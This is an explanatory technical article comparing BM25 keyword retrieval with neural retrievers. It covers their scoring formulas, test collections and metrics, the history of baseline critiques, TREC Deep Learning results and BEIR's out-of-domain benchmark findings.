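# BM25 against neural retrievers: benchmark results, performance on unfamiliar domains, and benchmark overfitting

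## How BM25 and neural retrievers score documents, and how they are tested

BM25 is a formula that ranks documents by how well their words match those in a search query, an approach researchers call lexical retrieval. It uses only word counts and two adjustable settings, with no learned model. Stephen Robertson and colleagues published it in 1994, in a report on their Okapi search system for the third Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation that the US standards agency NIST runs. BM25 is still in everyday use, mostly through Lucene, the open-source library that the search products Elasticsearch and Solr are built on.

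Around 2019, researchers began to build retrievers from pretrained language models such as BERT, a neural network from Google that turns each word of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the words around it. These neural retrievers can match a query to a document that expresses the same idea in different words, and BM25 became the standard baseline for evaluating them. Neural retrievers usually beat BM25 on the kind of data they were trained on. On other data, the result has depended on the model, the test and how carefully the test was labelled.

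### The BM25 formula

In Lucene's version, the score of a document $d$ for a query $q$ is

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-df_t+0.5}{df_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{tf_{t,d}}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L_d}{L_{avg}}\right)+tf_{t,d}}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $df_t$ the number that contain the word, $tf_{t,d}$ the number of times the word occurs in document $d$, $L_d$ the document's length in words, and $L_{avg}$ the average document length.

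The logarithm is the inverse document frequency (IDF), which gives rare words more weight. Lucene adds the 1 inside it to keep the weight positive. In the original formula, a word that occurs in more than half of the documents gets a negative weight, so containing a query word could lower a document's score.

The fraction on the right increases with each occurrence of a word, but by less each time. At $k_1=1.2$, in a document of average length, it is 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.625 for two and 0.81 for five, and it never reaches 1. A larger $k_1$ makes it level off more slowly. The setting $b$ runs from 0 to 1 and controls how strongly the formula corrects for length, since a long document will contain more of any word by chance. At $b=0.75$ and the same $k_1$, the fraction for a single occurrence is 0.32 in a document of twice the average length and 0.57 in one of half the average length.

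The values 1.2 and 0.75 are the defaults in Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity*. Academic work often uses 0.9 and 0.4, the defaults in the research toolkit Anserini. The choice can shift benchmark scores, but the exact form of the equation matters much less. In *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020) compared eight published variants on three collections of news articles, with everything else held fixed, and found no significant difference between any of them. On one collection, average precision ranged from 0.252 to 0.257. Choices such as which common words to drop often make a larger difference.

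A search engine computes BM25 scores using an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word and how often the word appears in each. The engine reads only the lists for the words in the query. Documents that appear in none of these lists score zero, so the engine doesn't have to evaluate the formula for them.

Take the query "Is AZD5153 active in prostate cancer?", where AZD5153 is the code name of an experimental cancer drug, and an invented collection of one million documents. Suppose that the drug's name occurs in 10 documents, "prostate" in 20,000 and "cancer" in 100,000, and leave out "is", "active" and "in" to keep the sums short. The three IDFs are then 11.46, 3.91 and 2.30. The index sends the engine to at most 120,010 documents. Here are the scores of four of them, all of average length, with $k_1=1.2$:

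| What the document contains | Score |
|---|---|
| AZD5153 once, neither of the other words | 11.46 × 0.455 = 5.21 |
| "prostate" and "cancer" five times each, no AZD5153 | (3.91 + 2.30) × 0.806 = 5.01 |
| "prostate" and "cancer" ten times each, no AZD5153 | (3.91 + 2.30) × 0.893 = 5.55 |
| All three words once each | (11.46 + 3.91 + 2.30) × 0.455 = 8.04 |

One mention of the drug outweighs five mentions each of "prostate" and "cancer". Ten mentions each are enough to overtake it, but however often those two words appear, a document without the drug's name cannot score above 6.21, the sum of their IDFs. A document that contains all three words once scores 8.04. This ranking suits someone looking for the drug, and BM25 produces it from word counts alone.

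A query word that does not occur in a document adds nothing to the document's BM25 score, even if the document contains a synonym. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" in the films. BM25 gives the passage some score for "lord" and "rings", but other passages about the films can share those words too. It cannot match "bad guy" to "villain", which would help single out the right passage. Researchers call this problem the lexical gap, or vocabulary mismatch. BM25 also ignores word order, so the queries "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give every document the same score.

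### Dense retrievers and how they learn

Karpukhin and colleagues built the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) to close that gap, and most later dense retrievers follow its design. Before any search, one BERT network converts each passage in the collection into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers taken from the network's output at a special token at the start of the text. Their collection contained 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. When a question arrives, a second BERT network converts it into a vector of the same length. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results.

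$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

A nearest-neighbour index then finds the passages whose vectors have the highest inner products with the query vector. Individual positions in these vectors don't stand for words. "Villain" and "bad guy" can have similar vectors because of how the model was trained, so the quality of the matches depends on that training.

That training is contrastive. Each example has a question, one relevant passage $p^+$ and $n$ irrelevant ones, the negatives, and the loss that training tries to reduce is

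$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\,\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

The loss is near zero when the relevant passage scores far above all the others, and it grows as any negative catches up.

How much a model learns from each example depends on the negatives. Suppose the relevant passage scores 12. A random passage about tax law that scores 2 contributes a loss of about 0.00005, so the network has almost nothing to correct. A hard negative, which is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question, might score 11 and contribute a loss of 0.31. DPR took its hard negatives from passages that BM25 ranked high for the question but that did not contain the answer. Its other negatives were the relevant passages for other questions in the same training batch, which took almost no extra computation to reuse. According to *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval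 for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021), with 128 questions in a batch and one BM25 negative for each, every question has 255 negatives, made up of 127 relevant passages from other questions and 128 passages from BM25.

Later systems mined harder negatives. ANCE, a dense retriever from Microsoft, searches the collection with an earlier state of its own encoder and uses high-ranking passages that aren't labeled relevant as negatives. Annotators label only a few passages per question, so an unlabeled passage that ranks high may well be a good answer, and training then pushes the model away from it. *RocketQA* (2020) used a slower, more accurate model to filter out probable false negatives before training on the remaining candidates.

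### One design, several encoders

In *A Proposed Conceptual Framework for a Representational Approach to Information Retrieval*, Lin (2021) argues that DPR, a neural network, and BM25, a formula over word counts, have the same form. Each uses one function to map the query to a vector and another to map the document to a vector, then compares the two vectors using their inner product (dot product). Researchers call such a system a bi-encoder.

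BM25 can also be written as an inner product of two vectors, each with one position for every word in the vocabulary. The document's vector holds the BM25 weight of each word it contains and zero everywhere else. The query's vector holds a 1 for each word in the query and zero elsewhere. In the worked example, the document with all three words once has the weights 5.21, 1.78 and 1.05 in three positions. The query has 1 in those same positions, so the inner product is 8.04, the same score as the formula gives. Such vectors are called sparse because nearly all of their hundreds of thousands of positions are zero. DPR's vector is dense, with 768 positions, all of them in use.

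Lin's second distinction is whether an encoder learns from labelled examples. DPR is dense and learned, while BM25 is sparse and not learned, apart from the tuning of $k_1$ and $b$. Lin argues that comparing the two is not like for like, because only DPR learns from labelled examples, and that no one should be surprised when it wins. The framework also allows for sparse, learned methods, several of which already existed.

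DeepCT (2019) used BERT to estimate how important each word in a document is, and replaced BM25's raw word counts with those estimates. It could only reweight words already in the document, so it did not close the lexical gap. docT5query addresses the gap by using a language model to write questions that the document might answer and appending them to the text. Ordinary BM25 then scores the expanded text.

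SPLADE, which Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *SPLADE*, introduced, does both jobs in one network. It relies on a part of BERT that the network acquired in pretraining, when its task was to guess hidden words: for each position in a text, this part outputs a number for every entry in the vocabulary, saying how well that entry would fit there. Jang, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Rescaling MLM-Head for Neural Sparse Retrieval*, set out what happens next in compact form. SPLADE replaces negative numbers with zero and passes the others through $\ln(1+x)$, which damps large values much as BM25 damps repetition. For each vocabulary entry it then keeps the highest value over all positions:

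$$v_t=\max_i\,\ln\left(1+\max(0,x_{i,t})\right)$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the value BERT outputs for vocabulary entry $t$ at position $i$. The model applies this formula to both the query and the document, and the score is the dot product of the two resulting vectors. A passage about a villain can have weight on "bad" even if the word never occurs in it. Training adds a penalty for every nonzero weight, because otherwise the network would put some weight on nearly every entry and make a word index useless. The rest of the training is contrastive, with hard negatives, as for DPR.

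The vocabulary is BERT's own, with about 30,000 entries, many of them fragments of words. A name like AZD5153 has no entry, so it is split into several pieces, whereas BM25 with an ordinary word index keeps it whole. The scheme is also sensitive to the overall size of BERT's outputs, because nothing normalises the dot product. When Jang and colleagues replaced BERT with ModernBERT, a newer and stronger network, and kept the same training recipe, the resulting retriever was far worse. It recovered when they divided one matrix of the new network by 8 or 16 before training.

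### Late interaction and rerankers

A single dense vector has to sum up everything a passage says. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, kept one vector per token instead, a token being a word or a piece of one. ColBERT encodes the documents in advance and the query on arrival, as DPR does, but what it stores for a document is a set of vectors. To score a document it takes each token of the query in turn, finds the document token whose vector is most similar, notes that similarity, and adds up the results:

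$$S(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;Q_i\cdot D_j$$

The vectors all have length one, so each product is a cosine between -1 and 1. Khattab and Zaharia call this step late interaction, because the query and document are compared only at the end. The method resembles keyword search. If the similarity were 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others, the formula would count how many of the query's tokens occur in the document, as *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) points out. ColBERT also gives partial credit for similar tokens, so "villain" in a document can earn most of a point for "guy" in the query. The drawback is the storage it needs, which its successor *ColBERTv2* (2021) set out to reduce.

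A reranker, or cross-encoder, processes the query and document together from the start. monoBERT, an early example, joins the query and one document into a single text and runs BERT on it, so that every word can affect how the network represents every other word. A final layer turns the result into one relevance score. This is the most accurate method described here and by far the slowest, because nothing about a document can be computed before the query is known. Scoring a thousand candidates takes a thousand runs of BERT. Rerankers therefore work on a short list, which BM25 has often supplied, and they cannot recover a relevant document that the first stage left out.

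Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) introduced BEIR, a benchmark of 18 search datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and news. They also timed systems of each type on one million short Wikipedia entries.

| System | Type | Time per query | Index size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | lexical | 20 ms (CPU) | 0.4 GB |
| SPARTA | learned sparse | 20 ms (CPU) | 12 GB |
| TAS-B | dense | 14 ms (GPU), 125 ms (CPU) | 3 GB |
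| ColBERT | late interaction | 350 ms (GPU) | 20 GB |
| BM25, then a cross-encoder on its top 100 | reranker | 450 ms (GPU), 6,100 ms (CPU) | 0.4 GB |

SPARTA, an early learned sparse model, had a large index because it kept 2,000 non-zero weights for every document. The times come from 2021 hardware, but the order from fastest to slowest follows from the models' designs.

Because lexical and dense retrievers fail on different queries, many systems, called hybrids, run both and merge the results. Karpukhin and colleagues took the top 2,000 passages from each of BM25 and DPR and ranked the combined set by the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the DPR score. They chose the weight of 1.1 on development data.

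### Test collections

Researchers compare retrievers on a test collection, which consists of a set of queries, a corpus of documents to search, and relevance judgements that record which documents answer which queries. Some judgements are yes or no, while others are graded, for example as not relevant, partly relevant or relevant.

Most test collections are too large for people to judge every pair of query and document. TREC-COVID, a collection of scientific papers about the pandemic and one of the 18 datasets in BEIR, has 50 queries and 171,332 documents, which makes over 8.5 million pairs. Assessors judged 66,336 of them, less than one per cent. The organisers chose these pairs by pooling, which means they collected the top results of the participating systems and had assessors judge those. Scoring then treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant. A later retriever that works differently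 from the systems in the pool may return relevant documents that no assessor judged, and these count against it.

Other collections have far fewer labels per query. MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of questions from the Bing search engine and 8.8 million web passages, is the usual training set for neural retrievers. Most of its queries have only one passage labelled relevant, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* that the true number is probably higher.

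### From a ranking to a score

The main measure on BEIR is nDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, gives it for one query as

$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

where $rel_i$ is the label of the document at rank $i$ and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ranking. With yes-or-no labels a relevant document has a gain of 1 and an irrelevant one a gain of 0. (With graded labels some tools use the grade itself as the gain, so scores from two tools may differ.)

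Suppose a query has three documents labelled relevant, and a retriever puts them at ranks 2, 5 and 40. The document at rank 2 adds 1/log₂3, or 0.631, to the DCG, and the one at rank 5 adds 1/log₂6, or 0.387. The one at rank 40 adds nothing because nDCG@10 counts only the first ten results, so the DCG is 1.018. A perfect ranking would put the three at ranks 1, 2 and 3, for a DCG of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. The nDCG@10 is 1.018 divided by 2.131, or 0.48.

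If the document at rank 1 was a hole and an assessor later judges it relevant, the DCG rises to 2.018. The perfect ranking then has four relevant documents and a DCG of 2.562, so the score becomes 0.79 even though the retriever has not changed.

Two other measures can be computed from the same ranking. Recall@100 is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results. Here it is 3 out of 3, or 1.0. It is the measure that matters if a reranker will sort the results afterwards. MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) depends only on the first relevant document. Each query scores 1 divided by that document's rank, or 0 if the first ten results contain no relevant document, and the scores are averaged over the queries. With the original labels, this query scores 1/2. MRR is the usual measure on MS MARCO, where most queries have only one labelled passage.

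A test is in-domain for a model if the model trained on the same kind of data, and zero-shot if the model had no training examples from that data. BEIR includes Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. This dataset is in-domain for DPR, which trained on it, but zero-shot for a model that trained only on MS MARCO. Thakur and colleagues also report MS MARCO scores, but keep them out of the zero-shot comparison.

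Researchers summarize BEIR results with the macro-average, the plain mean of the dataset scores, which gives every dataset equal weight regardless of size. Touché-2020, a set of debate topics, has 49 queries and CQADupStack, a set of forum questions, has 13,145, so one Touché query moves the average about 268 times as much as one CQADupStack query. The mean can also hide large differences on individual datasets. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 0.429 for BM25 and 0.428 for the learned sparse model uniCOIL, but uniCOIL scored higher on Natural Questions (0.425 to 0.329) and lower on Quora, a duplicate-question task (0.662 to 0.789).

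Kamalloo and colleagues also argue that a significance test on the macro-average would mean little because the datasets differ so much in size and labelling, and they ask researchers to report results on all 18. Many report fewer, partly because some of the datasets are not freely available. Velev uses the 14 public ones and Jang and colleagues use 13, so their averages cannot be compared with an average over all 18.

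## 1994 to 2020: BM25 as the baseline, and the first neural wins

### Okapi at TREC

BM25 came out of three years of trial and error at City University in London, where Robertson's group built the Okapi search system and entered it in each of the first three TREC evaluations. For the first, the group ranked documents only by how rare their matching words were, ignoring how often a word occurred and how long the document was. Robertson, Walker and colleagues call those results "undistinguished, although not among the worst" in *Okapi at TREC-3*. Their software could not handle documents over 64K, so it cut short the longest few hundred. They later noticed that this had accidentally improved the results by hiding the formula's tendency to favour long documents, few of which were relevant. When the group reran the search on the full texts, the share of relevant documents among the first five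 results fell from 0.50 to 0.37.

For the second TREC, the group added word frequency and document length. Two of the many formulas they tried worked well: BM11, which corrected word counts fully for length, and BM15, which left them uncorrected. Hardware failures spoiled the official runs, but later reruns came close to the best results from other groups. BM25, built for TREC-3 in 1994, combines the two formulas through a setting $b$, which gives BM11 at $b=1$ and BM15 at $b=0$. The group usually set $b$ to about 0.75. They published no scores for different settings and said only that the new function could give "slightly improved results, at the cost of another parameter to be guessed".

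Query expansion gave a larger gain. The group ran a first search, assumed the top 30 documents were relevant, selected 40 terms from them and searched again. On 50 test topics this raised average precision from 0.302 to 0.333. Average precision is the mean, over all relevant documents, of the share of results down to each one's rank that are relevant. For relevant documents at ranks 2, 5 and 40, it is (1/2 + 2/5 + 3/40)/3, or 0.325.

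Open-source toolkits such as Lucene and Terrier later made BM25 free to use. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) calls it the starting point of many ranking systems in research and industry. Researchers also often used BM25 as the first stage for the neural rerankers they compared with it.

### A decade of gains that did not accumulate

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathered results on TREC collections from a decade of papers at two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008). Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but the best scores showed little sign of rising. The baselines were generally weak, often scoring below the median system in the original TREC evaluation, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic TREC run.

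*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by the same four researchers, including Armstrong and Zobel, covers 108 papers with usable scores. These papers used 83 different test collections, made by cutting up or combining 11 original ones, so few results were directly comparable. On the TREC-7 collection, the public Terrier system, running BM25 with query expansion, had an average precision of 0.248. Only four results published since Terrier's release in 2005 were higher. Scores on a 2003 web search task, however, did improve over the years.

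Armstrong and colleagues accept that chance could make the best TREC run an unfair yardstick, since some system in a large field will do well by luck, but they point out that only the original entrants worked without hindsight. In *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, they also ran five public search systems on nine TREC collections to get a common yardstick for each year's entries, and found no overall improvement.

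The title of the main paper refers to how gains combine. Suppose one technique adds synonyms to the query and another adds words from the top results. Each may improve a plain keyword search by finding documents that use different words, but using both may work little better than using either alone. If researchers always test new ideas against the plain search, each one looks like progress while the best available system does not improve.

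### Neural rankers against a tuned baseline

Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, made the same complaint about neural ranking, three years before publishing the encoder framework described above. He compared the scores of two unnamed recent neural papers with those of BM25 plus RM3, a query expansion method from 2004 that works much as Okapi's did. The comparison used Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles with about 250 queries and unusually thorough relevance judgements. Lin tuned BM25 by trying every combination of 40 values of $k_1$ and 19 values of $b$.

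The first paper reported an average precision of 0.297 for its best neural model, and the tuned BM25 with RM3 also scored 0.297. The second paper reported 0.272, against 0.238 for its own BM25. Lin's BM25 scored 0.253 without expansion and 0.299 with it. Lin suspected that researchers put less effort into tuning baselines than their own models, since a better baseline leaves a smaller improvement to report. He limited the argument to models trained without search companies' click logs, and acknowledged that two papers could not represent the whole literature.

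In a 2019 follow-up, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, reviewed the whole literature on Robust04, covering 130 papers from 2005 to 2018 plus a few later ones. They could extract average precision from 109 papers, 18 of them neural. In 36 of these, the baseline was below the median TREC 2004 entry. In 65, including 12 of the neural papers, even the best result was below RM3 with default settings. The highest score, 0.369, dated from 2009.

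They then used five neural models from MatchZoo, a public toolkit, to rerank the output of the tuned BM25 with RM3. The final score was a weighted sum of the neural score and the original one. DSSM and CDSSM turn the query and the document into one vector each, as DPR later did. DRMM and KNRM compare every query word with every document word, and DUET combines the two approaches. All five learned only from the Robust04 judgements, with separate queries for training and testing.

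| System | Average precision | nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + RM3, tuned | 0.303 | 0.451 |
| with DSSM | 0.303 | 0.449 |
| with CDSSM | 0.300 | 0.447 |
| with KNRM | 0.304 | 0.444 |
| with DUET | 0.305 | 0.450 |
| with DRMM | 0.315 | 0.472 |

Only DRMM's gain was statistically significant, and it was about half the gain in DRMM's original paper, where average precision rose from 0.255 with a weaker BM25 to 0.279 with DRMM. DRMM is the most similar to BM25 of the five, with word frequency and rarity built into its design.

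Yang and colleagues limit their finding to the MatchZoo versions of these models, which may not be the best ones. Lin, Nogueira and Yates report that a second team got the same result in 2020 with more models and entirely different code, which largely resolves that doubt. The experiment still could not show whether the models were poor or just had too little training data, because a few hundred queries may not be enough to learn which words mean the same thing.

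### BERT and MS MARCO

MS MARCO removed the shortage of training queries. Its passage-ranking task has 502,940 of them, about two thousand times as many queries as Robust04 has in total. Microsoft built the dataset by collecting the top ten passages that Bing returned for each query and having annotators mark the ones that answered it. This gave 532,761 labels, just over one per query.

Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, trained a BERT reranker on this data and used it to reorder the first 1,000 passages from BM25. They posted the result three months after Google released BERT. These are the scores on MS MARCO's development queries:

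| System | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25, untuned | 0.167 |
| BM25, tuned | 0.184 |
| KNRM | 0.218 |
| IRNet, the previous leader | 0.278 |
| Conv-KNRM | 0.290 |
| BERT Large reranker | 0.365 |

The tuned BM25 score comes from Nogueira's thesis, *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval* (2019). KNRM, which had added nothing on Robust04, beat BM25 here, so the training data alone made a difference. Pretraining helped further, as BERT outperformed IRNet after training on only 100,000 question-passage pairs, under 0.3 per cent of the training set.

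On the public leaderboard's hidden test set, the top score rose from 0.281 to 0.359 in under a week. At least two other teams confirmed the result within weeks, and Lin soon withdrew the scepticism expressed in 2018. The gain also appeared on Robust04, where the older models had failed. Yang and colleagues report that CEDR, a ranker built on BERT, reached an nDCG@20 of 0.538, while their own tuned baseline scored 0.451 in a separate experiment.

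Nogueira and Cho also beat BM25 on TREC-CAR, where the query is a Wikipedia article title joined to a section title and the relevant passages are that section's paragraphs. BERT had an average precision of 0.335 against 0.153 for tuned BM25. Google had pretrained BERT on all of Wikipedia, including the test paragraphs, so as an early precaution against contamination, Nogueira and Cho pretrained a new copy on only the half that TREC-CAR sets aside for training.

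### The TREC Deep Learning tracks

The MS MARCO leaderboard relied on sparse labels and allowed repeated submissions. In 2019 TREC began a Deep Learning track that dealt with both problems. Participants could train on MS MARCO, but they submitted their rankings before any test labels existed. NIST assessors then judged pooled results on a four-point scale. The pools included results from neural systems, so unusual documents that those systems retrieved were less likely to go unjudged. The organisers also asked for strong keyword baselines, and received tuned BM25 with several kinds of query expansion.

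*Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) reports on 75 runs from 15 groups. In the document task, the best run built on a pretrained language model had an nDCG@10 of 0.726, 29 per cent higher than the best traditional run's 0.561, and it did better on 36 of the 43 test queries. In the passage task the gap was 37 per cent. The organisers suggest two reasons for the wider gap. A short passage has fewer chances to share a word with the query, which hurts BM25 more, and some teams had already practised on the public MS MARCO leaderboard, which covered only passages.

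Neural rankers kept their lead over keyword search. In the passage task it was 42 per cent in 2020 and 36 per cent in 2021, according to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025). The organisers attribute a rise to 125 per cent in 2022 partly to harder test queries, and they warn against comparing percentages between years. Four blind tests with good baselines leave little doubt that BERT-style rankers beat keyword search on the kind of query found in MS MARCO, but they did not test other kinds.

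### DPR and ANCE

BERT rerankers reordered BM25's results, but in 2020 DPR replaced BM25 as the first stage. Karpukhin and colleagues measured top-20 accuracy, the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages contains the answer. They trained a separate DPR model on each dataset and another on the first four datasets in the table combined.

| Dataset | BM25 | DPR, trained on that dataset | DPR, trained on the first four |
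|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 79.8 | 89.1 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 63.2 | 51.6 |

Karpukhin and colleagues' neural retriever needed only 1,000 training examples to beat BM25 on Natural Questions. BM25 did better on SQuAD, and they suggest two reasons. SQuAD's annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage, so the two share many words. The passages also come from only about 500 Wikipedia articles, so the training data is unbalanced.

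ANCE, which mines its negative training examples from the whole collection, extended the dense approach to web search. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* that it scored an nDCG@10 of 0.648 on the TREC 2019 passage task, against 0.506 for BM25. A BERT reranker was still well ahead, at 0.742. Long documents had been harder for dense models. On the document task, a dense model trained with DPR's mix of negatives scored 0.557, just under the best traditional run's 0.561, while ANCE scored 0.628.

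On MS MARCO's development queries, Xiong and colleagues report an MRR@10 of 0.330 for ANCE and 0.240 for BM25. Nogueira's thesis reports 0.184 for a tuned BM25. ANCE's lead is 0.09 over the first BM25 score and 0.146 over the second, so the size of a neural model's lead can depend considerably on which BM25 result it is compared with.

### Training and testing on the same kind of data

Nearly all of these wins were in-domain. A model trained on MS MARCO learns how people phrase questions to Bing, how long the passages are and what the annotators accepted as an answer, all of which applies to the test queries. BM25 learns none of this, but on a new collection it recalculates every word's rarity from the new documents, so a drug name such as AZD5153 gets a high weight wherever it is rare. A neural encoder keeps what it learned from the old collection until someone labels new data and retrains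 it.

Early evidence on whether the neural wins carried over to new data was limited and mixed. Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR on Natural Questions alone and tested it on WebQuestions and CuratedTREC, where it scored 69.9 and 86.3, far above BM25. But these are also short factual questions, and the passages came from the same copy of Wikipedia, so only the source of the questions had changed. The combined model, which was not trained on SQuAD, scored 51.6 on it, 17 points below BM25. All three tests used a single collection. In 2021, BEIR tested DPR and ANCE on many more collections, and both scored lower than BM25 on average.

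## 2021: BEIR tests retrievers outside their training domain

Thakur and colleagues released BEIR in April 2021 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. BEIR measures how well a retriever works, without further training, on data it wasn't trained on. Most organisations that want to search their own documents don't have thousands of labelled queries to train on, so they use a retriever trained on other data as it is.

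### The datasets and the systems

The 18 datasets are all in English and cover nine search tasks.

| Task | Datasets | Query | What the system should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical search | TREC-COVID, NFCorpus, BioASQ | a medical question or topic | research papers |
| Question answering | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FiQA-2018 | a question | a passage that answers it |
| Tweet retrieval | Signal-1M | a news headline | related tweets |
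| News retrieval | TREC-NEWS, Robust04 | a headline or topic | news articles |
| Argument retrieval | ArguAna, Touché-2020 | an argument or debate question | a counterargument (ArguAna) or relevant arguments (Touché) |
| Duplicate questions | CQADupStack, Quora | a question | the same question in other words |
| Entity retrieval | DBPedia | "Paul Auster novels" | the matching Wikipedia entries |
| Citation prediction | SCIDOCS | a paper's title | papers it cites |
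| Fact checking | FEVER, Climate-FEVER, SciFact | a claim | evidence for checking it |

The smallest collection, NFCorpus, has 3,633 documents, and the largest, BioASQ, has 14.9 million. Queries average 3 words in NFCorpus and 193 in ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument. To check that the domains differed, Thakur and colleagues compared word frequencies in each pair of datasets using weighted Jaccard similarity. They calculated each word's share of all the words in each dataset, added up the smaller share for each word, and divided by the sum of the larger shares. The result is 1 if both datasets use every word in the same proportion and 0 if they have no words in common. The similarity was low for most pairs from different domains.

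BEIR compared ten systems by nDCG@10. BM25 ran with Anserini's default settings, which did better than an Elasticsearch version and a version with RM3 query expansion. Eight of the nine neural systems were trained on MS MARCO, and the ninth, DPR, was trained on four question-answering datasets, including Natural Questions. None of the nine was trained on labelled queries from the benchmark's other datasets. The neural systems read at most the first 512 word pieces of each document.

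BEIR also tests TAS-B, a dense retriever that learns from the scores of slower, more accurate models, and GenQ, which is TAS-B after extra training on machine-written queries for each dataset.

### The results

In this table, the wins are counted from the published scores.

| System | Type | nDCG@10 on MS MARCO | BEIR average relative to BM25 | Datasets (of 18) where it beat BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
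| BM25 | lexical | 0.228 | | |
| DeepCT | learned sparse | 0.296 | −27.9% | 0 |
| SPARTA | learned sparse | 0.351 | −20.3% | 2 |
| docT5query | BM25 on expanded text | 0.338 | +1.6% | 12 |
| DPR | dense | 0.177 | −47.7% | 1 |
| ANCE | dense | 0.388 | −7.4% | 4 |
| TAS-B | dense | 0.408 | −2.8% | 8 |
| GenQ | dense | 0.408 | −3.6% | 6 |
| ColBERT | late interaction | 0.401 | +2.5% | 9 |
| BM25, then a cross-encoder | reranker | 0.413 | +11% | 16 |

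Models trained on MS MARCO beat BM25 on that dataset by 0.07 to 0.18 nDCG@10. On BEIR, only three of the nine neural systems beat BM25 on average. DPR beat BM25 only on Natural Questions, part of its training data, and lost to it on MS MARCO, which it had not trained on.

Thakur and colleagues reported these percentages. Simple averages of their published scores give slightly different figures, such as −44% for DPR and +12.5% for the reranker, and put docT5query just ahead of ColBERT. The same three systems score higher than BM25 either way.

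Scores on MS MARCO were a poor predictor of scores on other datasets. SPARTA scored slightly higher than docT5query on MS MARCO but far lower on BEIR. SPARTA and DeepCT rely on learned word weights, which transferred poorly to other datasets. docT5query uses BM25 to weight words, and BM25 recalculates the weights for each new collection.

These are the nDCG@10 scores on three contrasting datasets:

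| System | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Touché-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.329 | 0.465 | 0.367 |
| DeepCT | 0.188 | 0.407 | 0.156 |
| SPARTA | 0.398 | 0.351 | 0.175 |
| docT5query | 0.399 | 0.431 | 0.347 |
| DPR | 0.474 (in-domain) | 0.127 | 0.131 |
| ANCE | 0.446 | 0.306 | 0.240 |
| TAS-B | 0.463 | 0.383 | 0.162 |
| GenQ | 0.358 | 0.398 | 0.182 |
| ColBERT | 0.524 | 0.474 | 0.202 |
| Reranker | 0.533 | 0.523 | 0.271 |

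On Natural Questions, every neural system except DeepCT beat BM25, most by a wide margin. Kamalloo and colleagues warn that this may be weak evidence of how the systems perform on unfamiliar domains. Earlier work had found that, of all the BEIR datasets, scores on Natural Questions correlate best with scores on the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track, which draws on MS MARCO. Natural Questions may therefore be close to the domain of models trained on MS MARCO.

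BioASQ tests how well systems find PubMed papers that answer biomedical questions. Only ColBERT and the reranker beat BM25. The dense models also did poorly beyond the top ten results. ANCE found 46 per cent of the relevant papers in its first 100 results, against 71 per cent for BM25, so a reranker working from ANCE's list would have been missing more than half of the relevant papers.

The queries in Touché-2020 are debate questions, such as whether a government should let illegal immigrants become citizens. BM25 beat all nine neural systems. The reranker's result is the most striking, because it received BM25's own first 100 results and put them in a worse order. (Later work on the Touché labels and documents changed the size of this gap, though BM25 kept its lead.)

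### Rare words and names

Dense retrievers may do badly on BioASQ because of terms like AZD5153, the drug name that BM25 weighted heavily in the worked example above. Kamalloo and colleagues argue that a dense model has rarely, if ever, seen the name and so cannot give it a useful vector. They apply the same argument to TREC-COVID and to the tweets in Signal-1M. Thakur (2022), in the Stanford talk *Heterogenous Benchmarking*, adds that some words did not exist when a model was trained. Google released BERT before anyone had used the word "COVID-19", so nothing in its pretraining linked that word to "coronavirus".

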